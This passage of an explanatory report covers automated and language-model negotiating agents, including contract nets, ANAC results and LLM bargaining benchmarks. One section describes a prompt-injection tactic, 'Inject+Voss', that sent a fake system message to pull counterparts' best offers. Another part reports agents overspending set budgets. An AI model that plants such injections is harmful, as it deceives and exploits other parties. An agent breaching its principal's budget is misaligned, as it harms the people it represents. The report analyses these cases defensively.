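If bids are binding, a carrier has to honour its bid even if a van breaks down or a far better job appears an hour later, but if they aren't, it can promise the same van to several customers. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose a compromise called a levelled commitment contract. It sets a price and a penalty for each side, and either side can leave at any time, without giving a reason, by paying its penalty to the other. The contract allows this, so it isn't breach in the ordinary sense.

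Suppose a carrier expects to earn $20 from a retailer's delivery and can leave the contract by paying a $15 penalty. Another customer then offers a job that would earn it $60, and it has only one van. If it leaves, it makes $45 after the penalty, which is $25 more than if it stays. Whether this is good overall depends on how much the retailer loses. If losing the carrier costs the retailer $30, the retailer is down $15 after receiving the penalty, and the two together are $10 better off. If it costs the retailer $50, the retailer is down $35 and the two together are $10 worse off, but the carrier still gains by leaving. The penalty has to be high enough to make the carrier take the retailer's loss into account.

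The option to leave can also allow deals that would otherwise not happen. In an example adapted from Sandholm and Lesser, a retailer and a carrier are negotiating a delivery for next month. By then the retailer will find another carrier at some price between $0 and $100, and the carrier will find another job paying between $0 and $110, with every amount in each range equally likely. The retailer expects to pay $50 if it waits, and the carrier expects to earn $55, so no binding price suits both. If they instead agree on $52.50 and let the retailer leave by paying $30 and the carrier by paying $20, the retailer's expected cost falls to about $46 and the carrier's expected earnings rise to about $62. Both gain because each has a deal to fall back on and leaves only for a much better one.

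However, each side has a reason to wait for the other to leave first. The carrier with the $60 offer makes $45 if it leaves first and pays the $15 penalty. If the retailer leaves first and owes the same penalty, the carrier makes $75, which is $60 from the new job plus the $15. If the carrier waits and the retailer stays, the carrier makes only $20. Waiting therefore has the higher expected payoff if the carrier thinks the retailer is more than about 45% likely to leave.

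For next month's delivery, a carrier that simply compared its options would leave for any job paying more than $72.50, the agreed price plus its penalty. But the retailer has a 22.5% chance of leaving, so a carrier that has to decide first stays unless the other job pays more than about $87. If neither side knows what the other has decided, both hold out in the hope that the other will leave, and they can end up keeping a contract that each would have paid to leave. The gains in Sandholm and Lesser's example already account for the carrier's holding out.

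Sandholm and Lesser recommend making the two sides decide in a fixed order. The second to decide then knows what the first has done and has nothing to wait for. If they decide at the same time, each has a reason to answer last, so that it can claim to be staying if it sees the other leave. To prevent this, each can send its decision encrypted and release the key only after receiving the other's message. However, a side that wants to leave may still stay in the hope that the other will leave. Sandholm and Lesser also suggest penalties that rise over time, because agents that face only a small penalty for leaving might otherwise sign and abandon the same deal repeatedly.

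A more traditional solution is to list the events that release each side from the contract, such as a breakdown or a closed road. But no list will cover every such event, and the retailer can't easily check whether the carrier's van really broke down. With a set penalty, neither side has to prove why it withdrew.

Levelled commitment doesn't protect an agent from its own bad forecasts. In another of their examples, again recast as a delivery, a carrier turns down a job that pays a guaranteed $55 for a contract worth $60, which the retailer can leave by paying $10. The carrier believes the retailer's alternatives will cost at least $50, so it expects the retailer to stay. In fact they could cost anything from $0 to $100. The retailer leaves half the time, and the carrier then gets only the $10. On average the carrier earns $35.

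By 2001, according to Sandholm and Lesser, Mitsubishi had applied levelled commitment to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

### Losing a manager or a contractor

Some agents stop working without choosing to leave. In *Negotiation Protocol Comparison for Task Allocation in Highly Dynamic Environments*, Noack, Marsh and Shekh (2015) of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group compared five versions of the contract net in a simulated battle, where one team's agents divided up the job of destroying stationary targets. They ran every variation 1,000 times, with 10 to 100 agents.

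The extended version lets agents make provisional bids and change them before the final award. The distributed version has no manager after the announcement. Every agent sends its bid to all the others, and each works out the same ranking. The hybrid version starts as the original protocol and switches to the distributed version when agents stop replying. The simple version lets busy agents bid and leaves out the contractor's final report.

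| Version | Tasks completed, no agents lost | Tasks completed, every manager lost after announcing | Messages for 100 agents and 100 tasks, no agents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 0% | 19,592 |
| Extended | 99.98% | 0% | 40,158 |
| Distributed | 99.97% | 90.7% | 997,790 |
| Hybrid | 99.97% | 87.3% | 30,108 |
| Simple | 99.92% | 0% | 20,100 |

The distributed version kept working without managers but needed about 50 times as many messages as the original. It would also suit competing companies badly, because every carrier would see its rivals' bids. Losing the manager matters less in the delivery example, because if the retailer's agent fails, the retailer can restart it and announce the job again.

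Losing the contractor is worse. In all five versions, when an agent was destroyed after winning a task, nobody ever completed that task. Noack and colleagues suggest a time limit after which the manager offers the job to others. Smith pointed out in 1980 that a manager could detect a failed contractor and announce its task again, so the repair is old and simple, but a company has to make sure its software includes it. The simulation also assumed that every agent was honest and cooperative, so it did not test the effects of bad faith.

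### Contract nets with language models

Developers now apply the contract net to agents that run on language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version with the same steps as Smith's, in which each bid contains an estimated completion time, the bidder's confidence and the resources it needs. These are an agent's judgments about its own future work, unlike a list of sensors, and the agent could be honestly mistaken about all of them.

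*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) finds that existing agent protocols don't properly distinguish between what an agent claims about its own abilities and what others have attested. It proposes marking the difference and attaching a contract to each task, with limits such as a deadline and a budget. The contract added 525 bytes to a message, and checking a result against the deadline and budget took less than a millionth of a second, while a language model takes half a second to five seconds to respond. Computing overhead is therefore no reason to leave such limits out.

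*COALESCE* (2025), a paper on language-model agents that outsource tasks to one another, lists two older complaints about the contract net, that it can flood a large network with messages and that it handles failed tasks crudely. It cites remedies including sending announcements to fewer agents and setting a threshold for bidding.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, tested limits on what a contractor may consume. Their contracts specify a task's inputs and outputs, its resource and time limits, and its success criteria. An agent that delegates part of its task can't hand out more budget than it received. In their experiments, no delegation broke this rule, and contracts cut the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 90% in workflows that repeat a step many times. These results support putting hard limits in an award, but the experiments didn't test whether bids from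 language-model agents lead a manager to the right contractor.

### What to fix before the bidding

A retailer that wants its carriers' agents to bid should set the eligibility rules before inviting bids and base them on evidence from someone other than the bidder, such as the signed credentials used in trust negotiation. An A2A agent card isn't enough, because the carrier writes its own. If nobody eligible bids, the retailer's agent will have an incentive to relax the rules to get the job done. For chilled food, a person should decide whether to relax them.

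The case for fixing penalties is less clear. Sandholm and Lesser advise agents to choose penalties when making each contract, to suit the uncertainties of that job. They also report that setting penalties before the price can reduce the surplus, depending on how the two sides want to divide it.

But their calculations assume that each side has a fair idea of the other's alternatives, and the carrier that gave up $55 shows what can happen when one side doesn't. Separate penalties also make bids hard to compare. If one carrier bids $60 with a $5 penalty and another bids $64 with a $30 penalty, the retailer's agent has to guess how likely each is to leave. A reasonable compromise is to fix a formula in the contract, such as half the price for leaving a day ahead and the full price after that. The penalty then varies with the job, and the agents have nothing extra to negotiate. The contract should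 also set a deadline after which the retailer may give an unfinished job to someone else.

Price and arrival time are better left to the bids, because they depend on where the vans are that day. The choice among qualified carriers is also better left to the bids. But Davis and Smith thought the full exchange worthwhile only for large tasks. For a routine delivery that four carriers would make at nearly the same price, the retailer can send its usual carrier a directed award at the contract price and ask for bids only if that carrier refuses.

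## Bargaining over several terms: protocols and what the competitions found

In a contract net, each carrier sends one bid and the retailer's agent picks a winner. If the retailer would accept a wider delivery window in return for a lower price, its agent and the carrier's agent need a way to exchange several offers. They usually use the alternating-offers protocol, in which one agent makes an opening offer and the other accepts it, makes a counter-offer or leaves. The agents take turns until they agree, one of them leaves or time runs out.

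The protocol determines which moves are allowed, and the software must choose well among them. It needs a bidding rule to choose its next offer and an acceptance rule to decide when to take the counterpart's. It often also has a model that estimates the counterpart's preferences. Researchers have run tournaments between such programs since 2010, and more recently between agents that run on language models.

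### How an automated negotiator chooses its moves

Many bidding rules depend on the clock. The agent starts with an ambitious target and lowers it to its reservation value as the deadline approaches:

target at time *t* = *R* + (*O* − *R*) × (1 − *t*/*T*)^*g*

Here *O* is the opening level, *R* is the reservation value, *T* is the deadline, and the exponent *g* sets the pace of concession. Suppose the carrier's agent is selling a two-hour delivery that costs the carrier $60, and it opens at the contract's price cap of $95. If *g* is 0.5, the agent concedes slowly at first. Halfway to the deadline it still has 71% of its $35 range left, so it asks for about $85. If *g* is 2, it concedes early. At the halfway point it has 25% left and asks for about $69. Both reach $60 at the deadline.

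*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for the simplest agent in a freight tournament. The paper describes an exponent above 1 as slow to concede at first, but in this formula it makes the agent concede quickly at first.

If the retailer's agent follows the same kind of rule, opening at $55 and stopping at its mandate of $85, the price depends on both agents' styles:

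| Carrier's agent | Retailer's agent | Price at which they meet | Share of the time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | Yielding | $73 | 38% |
| Stubborn | Yielding | $81 | 64% |
| Yielding | Stubborn | $66 | 59% |
| Stubborn | Stubborn | $73 | 85% |

Each side gets a better price by being stubborn, whatever the other does. But two stubborn agents reach the same $73 price as two yielding ones and take more than twice as long. They are also more likely to miss the deal if one of them is slow to reply.

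When the agents bargain over several terms, each targets a level of gain instead of a price. At half time the stubborn carrier's agent wants a gain of about $25, which it can get from a two-hour window at $85, a whole-day window at $60 or a whole-week window at $55. On an ordinary day the retailer would gain $15 from the first, $30 from the second and nothing from the third. The carrier's agent should therefore offer the whole day, which the retailer is most likely to accept.

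To find that offer, the agent needs a model of the opponent, which it can build from what the counterpart holds on to and what it rejects. If the retailer's agent keeps raising its price but never gives up the two-hour window, the window probably matters a lot that day. The agent in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) revises its estimate of the counterpart's reservation value each time the counterpart rejects a price. The counterpart can bluff in both cases, and one competition, ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, now rewards agents for misleading their opponents.

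Under a common acceptance rule, an agent accepts any offer at least as good as the one it was about to make. On its last turn, it accepts anything better than its reservation value.

### Sixteen years of ANAC

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), who help organise it, report in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* that it had 7 participants in its first year and more than 850 in total by 2025.

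Contestants submit programs that negotiate with one another in a round-robin. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the organisers define the terms, the possible values of each, and each agent's preferences, which stay private and fixed during the negotiation. In the classic format, an agent's score for a deal is a weighted sum of its scores for each term. For example, price and the window might each be scored from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

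The organisers rank agents by their average individual score, and often separately by social welfare, the sum of both sides' scores. *ChargingBoul* (2025), written by entrants in the 2022 edition, describes both measures. The two can favour different agents, since a tough bargainer that loses many deals may still score well individually while leaving a lot of surplus unclaimed.

Simple strategies have done surprisingly well. Most entries up to the early 2020s, including the winners, followed hand-written rules, according to *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024). An even simpler strategy, MiCRO, ranks every possible deal from best to worst for its own side and starts by offering the best. It moves one step down the list each time the counterpart makes a new offer, and repeats earlier offers when the counterpart does. MiCRO has no model of the opponent and ignores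 how much time is left, yet it outperformed the strongest entries from four ANAC editions, as de Avila-Armenta and colleagues recount.

That result may mean that modelling the opponent is a waste of effort, or that the test was too easy. MiCRO did well by exploiting regularities in ANAC's classic scenarios, where scores are simple weighted sums. A company whose preferences don't fit that pattern can't assume MiCRO would do as well for it. For instance, a retailer might care about the delivery window only when the goods are chilled.

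ANAC has since made its tasks harder. In the 2025 main league, one agent bargained with several others in turn, and its score depended on the whole set of deals. In one scenario, a buyer wanted about ten units and could get them from several sellers, so buying eight from the first changed the value of every later deal. The number of possible combinations of deals grows exponentially, and Aydoğan and colleagues say the entrants' biggest difficulty was running out of memory.

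Two agents tied for first place with a score of 0.399. One, RUFL, built a tree of possible later deals, estimated how likely each was, and stopped searching at a fixed depth. The other, SAC Agent, conceded over time, much as in the formula above, but at a pace it had learned by trial and error. The organisers say that ignoring later deals limits performance, but SAC Agent and the third-place agent both ignored them.

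Scores differed far more between the two roles than among these leaders. SAC Agent scored 0.733 as the agent dealing with several others, but 0.064 as one of those others. The final score is the average of the two.

### Factories with linked contracts

The second main contest, ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League*, is closer to what companies do. Each agent runs a simulated factory that must buy its materials from other agents and sell its products to them, with no central market. An agent can be in several private negotiations at once, and the value of each depends on the others. For example, a factory that has agreed to buy 100 units of steel but has found a customer for only 60 units of its product should value additional steel less than it did before the purchase.

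The simulation also imposes some contracts that agents can't negotiate, for raw materials at one end of the chain and final products at the other. In the OneShot track, products perish at the end of each simulated day, and agents bargain over price and quantity. In the Standard track they also bargain over delivery dates, and factories can store goods at a cost. An earlier track let a team's agents collude with one another.

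In the league, an agent that doesn't deliver what it agreed to pays a penalty, so the difficult part is to avoid promising too much while several negotiations are still open. If it offers the same 40 units to three buyers and all three accept, it owes 120 units. Sandholm's dispatch centres had the same problem with pending bids.

The winners in 2025 were cautious. Two of the joint winners of the OneShot track were CostAverseAgent, which put avoiding losses ahead of making a profit, and AlmostEqualAgent, which aimed for roughly equal shares to agree quickly. The Standard winner, AS0, calculated a minimum price from expected production and storage costs, so that every sale should add to its profit. For the second year running, the winners of both tracks relied on market-specific rules instead of elaborate models of their opponents. Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that robustness and cost control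 often do better than complex modelling when markets are volatile and negotiations overlap.

That fits a retailer with many small, frequent deliveries, because misjudging what one carrier wants costs less than booking three vans for the same load. The scores also suggest there may be little left to gain in the OneShot game, because the top four agents were within about 0.2% of one another and included the previous year's winner. In ANAC's late 2026 standings, two of the 2025 OneShot winners were still in the top five, but AS0 had slipped to tenth of 22 in the more complex Standard track.

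### Warm and dominant agents in the MIT competition

Agents in ANAC's main leagues exchange structured offers. In early 2025, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues tested agents that bargain in ordinary language instead (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Participants from dozens of countries wrote the prompts, or instructions, for the agents. Every agent ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so only the prompts differed.

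In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents haggled over a chair and negotiated two contracts with several terms each, one for a rental and one for a job. In every exercise, each agent negotiated with every other agent twice, once in each role. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations in total. The researchers scored what an agent won for itself, the total value the pair created, the number of messages they needed, and the impression the agent left on its counterpart.

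To find out whether an agent's manner also mattered, they had another model, GPT-4.5, rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts by hand and largely agreed with GPT-4.5. Agreement was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 would be perfect.

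Warm agents won more for themselves on average, but only because they reached more deals. The table multiplies the paper's estimates to show the expected effect of a prompt that is 50 points warmer:

| Negotiation | Average result | Effect over all negotiations | Effect where the agents reached a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | $37.34 | +$6.00 | −$6.00 |
| Used chair | $27.64 | +$3.00 | −$1.00 (not statistically significant) |
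| Job contract | 1,634 points | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 points | −90 points |

Dominance had a narrower effect. It didn't significantly change the chance of a deal. In completed deals, an agent whose prompt was 50 points more dominant gained about $4 on the chair and 28 points on the job contract, with no clear effect on the table or the rental.

Warmth mattered because so many negotiations failed. The agents reached a deal in 69% of the job negotiations and 63% of the rentals. Without a deal, each side got 500 points. With one, a pair in the job exercise typically shared about 4,300, so each failure lost the pair about 3,300 points. The shared total hardly varied from deal to deal. Some agents still created far more value on average than others, mostly because they reached deals more often, not because they found better trades. For a company choosing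 between bargaining and fixed terms, the failure rate is the most important number in the study, because a contract that both sides have already signed avoids these impasses.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the advice to be warm. Warmth and dominance together explained at most about 1% of the variation in what agents earned and at most about 4% of the variation in the impression they left. The researchers also didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways too. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal.

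Participants who competed in both rounds nevertheless made their agents less warm and more dominant for the final, after seeing how their first attempts had done. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one agent, "The Art of the Deal", that was told to win by ruthless tactics. Its counterparts often walked away, so it won little for itself. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get the most out of the deal, and it did well at both.

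Two tactics worked because the counterpart was a language model. The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to reason step by step before each negotiation, working out its goals, the importance of each term and when to leave. Human negotiators get the same advice, but they would rarely follow it before each of nearly 400 negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the agent with the most points in the multi-term exercises used this method and also had instructions to hide its reasoning from the other side.

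The other tactic was prompt injection, in which one agent plants text that its counterpart mistakes for an instruction. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent what looked like a system message, asking the counterpart to list three offers, from its opening one to its best and final one, and promising that the answers "will not be visible to me". When the counterpart later proposed something worse than the best offer it had listed, Inject+Voss pushed back. Inject+Voss was among the best at winning value for itself, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which hurt its overall score.

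In the delivery example, such a trick would reveal the retailer's $85 mandate in the first message. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so its susceptibility is weak evidence about current models. But keeping the reservation value out of the language model's prompt removes this risk for any model. A separate program can hold the figure and check each offer against it.

### GLEE and agents that hardly use a language model

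The GLEE Competition ran online from 1 to 29 August 2026, with $6,000 in prizes. Agents played live against other agents and people in three kinds of game, based on the benchmark introduced in *GLEE* (2024). In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a pot of money that loses value each round. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over one price. In persuasion, a seller tells a buyer about the quality of a product. None of these games involves trading one term for another, so GLEE mainly tests haggling and credibility.

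Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe their winning agent in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*. Between games, the language model GPT-5.5 wrote and revised the agent's strategy through 725 versions. During the games, ordinary code made nearly all the decisions, each in less than a millisecond. Early on, a second language model also judged some moves, but it agreed with the code in all but one case, so the agent stopped using it. A company can test such code before using it, just as it can test an access policy.

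The code bargained harder as it evolved. In the bargaining game, the final version asked for 55% of the pot in all 63 recorded situations where its opening rule applied. Fu and colleagues say the scoring encourages this. GLEE compares a player's payoff with those of others who played the same role under the same conditions, and adjusts only for the strength of the opponent, so a deal gets no extra credit for making both sides richer. A company that developed its agent by the same measure would get one that is good at claiming a share of the surplus but has no incentive to enlarge it.

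Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered an agent that used no language model during play and finished 26th of 71 ranked accounts. When they replayed its bargaining games with the strategy that game theory prescribes for two perfectly rational players, the score fell sharply. The other players mostly wanted something near an even split, so demanding the theoretical share lost deals. Splitting everything evenly also scored much worse than the final strategy, which based its demands on what players in the same position had obtained.

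Their results also show a danger of deadlines. In the negotiation game, the agent often waited until just before the last round, then proposed a price at its estimate of the other side's reservation value. Its counterparts accepted 670 of 738 such offers over the season, which makes sense for an agent that would otherwise get nothing. In the games after the agent's final revision, these deals gave it a median of 99% of the surplus. At that share, the retailer in the delivery example would pay about $99.60 for a delivery that cost the carrier $60.

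A pre-agreed contract can give both agents a better alternative if bargaining fails. If the retailer and the carrier agree that an $80 two-hour delivery goes ahead whenever their agents fail to reach a deal, neither agent has to accept anything worse. The agents can still bargain over a wider delivery window, but any change must be one that both sides want.

GLEE also produced mixed new evidence on modelling opponents. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, analysed 298,357 games and classed 45% of opponents in the negotiation game as hardline and 28% as collaborative. When they gave their agents a more detailed description of each opponent's behaviour, the agents' scores rose by 2 to 6 percentile points, depending on the game, but the differences were too uncertain to rule out no effect. *How Far Can an Agent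 Push?* (2026) reports randomised trials in which prices learned from opponents' responses helped in negotiation, but a more refined model didn't help in bargaining.

### From a tournament to a company's own deals

A tournament gives every agent an exact list of what each outcome is worth, but the retailer has no such list. Before its agent can trade a wider window for a lower price, somebody has to establish that a whole-day window costs the retailer $10 on most days and $50 on certain Fridays. If those figures are wrong, even a skilled agent will bargain for the wrong deal, and no competition result would reveal the error.

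In a tournament, the software also carries out the deals. In the MIT competition, agents earned their points as soon as they agreed. The supply-chain league does make agents responsible for promises they can't keep, but the simulation records every shortfall and charges the penalty, so nobody disputes whether the goods arrived damaged or whose fault it was. If a contest ended at agreement, a carrier's agent that won good prices by promising early arrivals would score very well whether or not the carrier could keep those promises.

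An agent's rank also depends on which other agents take part and how many are on each side. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested this in a simulated freight market with invented prices. Agents using nine strategies bargained over rates as both shippers and carriers, with six turns each. An algorithm then matched shippers with carriers using the rates they had agreed, so a carrier that bargained hard could lose the job to a cheaper one. The researchers ran the market with equal numbers on both sides, then with too few carriers, then with too few shippers.

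No strategy led in every condition and role. One carrier agent, trained by trial and error in isolated negotiations, beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, its share of successful matches fell from 62% to 16%, because it had never learned to compete for customers. Another version, trained against rivals, found a match more than 91% of the time. But as a shipper it earned less than all eight rivals in two of the three conditions. The researchers traced this to a mismatch between its training data and the market data.

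They also entered nine openly available language models, which had up to 72 billion parameters and were well behind the best models of 2026. These lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest conventional programs and won none. One of the larger models made a match only 2.5% of the time, mostly because its replies took longer than the 90 seconds allowed.

A retailer choosing a negotiating agent should therefore test candidates with its own costs and in the markets it expects to face. An agent that gets good prices in March, when carriers have empty vans, may leave the retailer without deliveries in December.

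## How well language-model agents bargain

A company choosing a negotiating agent should check whether the agent creates value, who gets that value, and whether the agent ever signs a deal that loses the company money, because an agent can do well on any two of these and badly on the third.

On an ordinary day in the delivery example, the best available deal is the whole-day window, with a surplus of $55. If the agents settle on the two-hour window instead, the surplus is only $40, 73% of the maximum. If they agree on the whole day at $62, the retailer gets $28 of the $55, about half. If the retailer's agent accepts the whole day at $95, the surplus is still $55, but the retailer loses $5 because the window is worth only $90 to it. The contract's price range of $55 to $95 allows this loss.

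### Value created, and value lost to delay

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents on nine models and applied all three tests. The models were a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Their main figures come from 2,160 of these negotiations, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. The agents negotiate a quantity and a total payment, taking turns for up to ten rounds and sending free-text messages with their offers. If they don't reach a deal, both get nothing.

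The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy, given what it can infer from the other's moves. In this game, a rational buyer that moves first proposes a contract that the seller accepts in round one. A rational seller that moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A low-demand buyer refuses, which reveals its low demand, and makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round two. Under equilibrium play, negotiations last 1.25 rounds on average.

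The language-model agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, partly because of the opening offer. When the seller went first, it proposed about 60 units on average, midway between the two levels of demand. With the study's figures, that quantity loses about $370 of surplus in both cases, because a high-demand buyer could have sold more and a low-demand buyer ends up with about 20 unsold units.

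The experiment measures the loss from extra rounds by multiplying each side's profit by a patience factor for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of $100 is worth $90 in round two and $81 in round three. The factors ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and on these assumptions delay cost 21% to 34% of the surplus.

That figure is the result of what Liang and Xu call a stress test, not a forecast. Agents exchange offers in seconds, and a retailer loses nothing by waiting another ten seconds for a price. When Liang and Xu removed the discounting, the agents took more rounds (4.02, compared with 3.39 in the matching runs) and captured about the same surplus before any discount. A loss of this size becomes plausible only when each round's delay does real harm, for instance because a person must approve every counter-offer while the van waits.

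Before discounting, the flagship models captured 98.9% of the surplus and the baseline models 91.0%. The flagships took more rounds, 3.25 compared with 2.75. Across all nine models, poor contract terms caused 63% of the shortfall, failed deals caused 24%, and contracts that lost one side money caused the rest.

Liang and Xu gave their agents every relevant figure, including the formula for profit, but a company's agent first has to learn what its principal wants. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested this with employees in six offices who each offered a book and wanted another in return. Each person's agent learned about their taste in a five-minute chat. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with people's own rankings on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The market fell short of the best possible exchange mostly because the agents lacked information about people, rather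 than because they traded badly.

### Deals that lose money

Liang and Xu told every agent to reject any contract that would lose its side money. In self-play, the baseline models still produced such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the mid-tier models in 0.6%, and the flagships in none.

These contracts can look safe. For example, a seller might offer 60 units for $2,520, or $42 each, when the product resells at $60. A high-demand buyer can expect to make about $1,075, but a low-demand buyer can expect to sell only about 40 units, take in about $2,395 and lose about $125. In 79% of the errors, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn, and in the rest the seller agreed to less than its costs.

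The baseline models differed greatly in how often their negotiations ended in a losing contract: 36.2% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the only two of the nine models that don't reason step by step before answering. They are also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

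In 720 negotiations, the flagship models never agreed to a contract that lost money for either side. When Liang and Xu paired flagships from different companies in another 1,440, they found three such contracts, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller. Across all 2,160 negotiations, that is about one in 700. At that rate, a retailer that booked 50,000 deliveries a year would have about 70 losing contracts.

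Agents also break explicit budgets. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes experiments on consumer bargaining by Zhu, Pei and colleagues (2025), in which the buyer's agent was given a budget. In one case the buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought the phone, overspending by $400. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a buying agent on the open model Llama-3.3-70B went over budget 15.6% of the time.

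A high rate of agreement can be a sign of poor bargaining. In the freight tournament described earlier, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues entered small versions of DeepSeek-R1 as carriers. The two smallest, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, found a customer 90% and 97% of the time, respectively, but lost money on average. The same models made a profit as shippers, so a company that had tested them only as buyers would not have discovered these losses.

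The remedy is an ordinary program that calculates the principal's profit before the agent can accept any deal. Liang and Xu consider this check essential for weak models and recommend lighter monitoring for strong ones. But the calculation takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to omit it for any model. A signed spending limit of the kind AP2 uses would have stopped the $900 phone purchase but not the 60-unit contract, because whether that contract loses money depends on the buyer's private demand forecast. The buyer therefore has to run the check itself.

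### Who gets the surplus

When both sides used the same model, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures don't show which company's models are the better bargainers, since any gain for the model as buyer was a loss for the same model as seller. For that, Liang and Xu paired the flagships with one another. The table combines those results with the self-play ones and gives the buyer's share in each pairing:

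| Seller | GPT-5.2 buying | Gemini-3-Pro buying | Qwen3-Max buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller against every buyer and the strongest buyer against every seller. Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings, where it averaged 67% as a buyer. But half of that average comes from buying from Qwen3-Max, and Qwen3-Max's own average in mixed pairings includes no seller that weak. As sellers, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro were close.

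A retailer that wants an agent to buy deliveries should therefore test candidates as buyers, against the models its carriers are likely to use. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* also found that results depended on whether a model was buying or selling. As a seller, Gemini-2.5-Pro kept 72.6% of the surplus but had the lowest agreement rate of any seller tested, 91.7%.

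Of two OpenAI models, the more capable one did better as both seller and buyer. GPT-5.2 made $931 on average when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which made $680 when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 earned more as a seller partly by holding out longer.

In the consumer experiments, according to Stanford HAI, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. Weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit. A small change in price can cause a large change in profit when margins are thin. If a delivery costs the carrier $60 and sells for $80, a 2% price cut reduces the carrier's profit by 8%.

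*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) extends the comparison to newer models, which ran a simulated shop and bargained with its suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 captured 81% of the available bargaining range, and Kimi K2.6, the weakest model, captured 60%. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the kind of supplier. Nearly all completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended in a deal, so the models differed much more in the prices they got than in how often they reached a deal. However, the agents abandoned 10.9% of the negotiations they had opened mid-year, and a count of completed negotiations leaves these out.

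### Project Deal and the unnoticed disadvantage

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran in December 2025, in which agents traded employees' real belongings. Each of the 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office received a budget of $100. Claude, the company's model, interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone.

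Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants then met to exchange the goods, but they honoured only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

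Random assignment makes the comparison between the models unusually reliable. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. From all 782 deals in the four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, about 13% and 12% of the $20.05 average price. In one case, Opus sold a person's broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates are less reliable than the deal counts because the agents chose which deals to make, and Opus may also have found better opportunities.

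The participants saw the results of all four markets before answering a survey, but they didn't know which models had represented them. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their outcome with Opus and 11 preferred their outcome with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

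With only 28 people, the survey could have missed a modest preference for Opus. People may also have cared more about which items they got than about two or three dollars. For example, one agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had, a mistake that a lower price would not have fixed. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge an agent by user satisfaction, as Pactum does in its supplier surveys.

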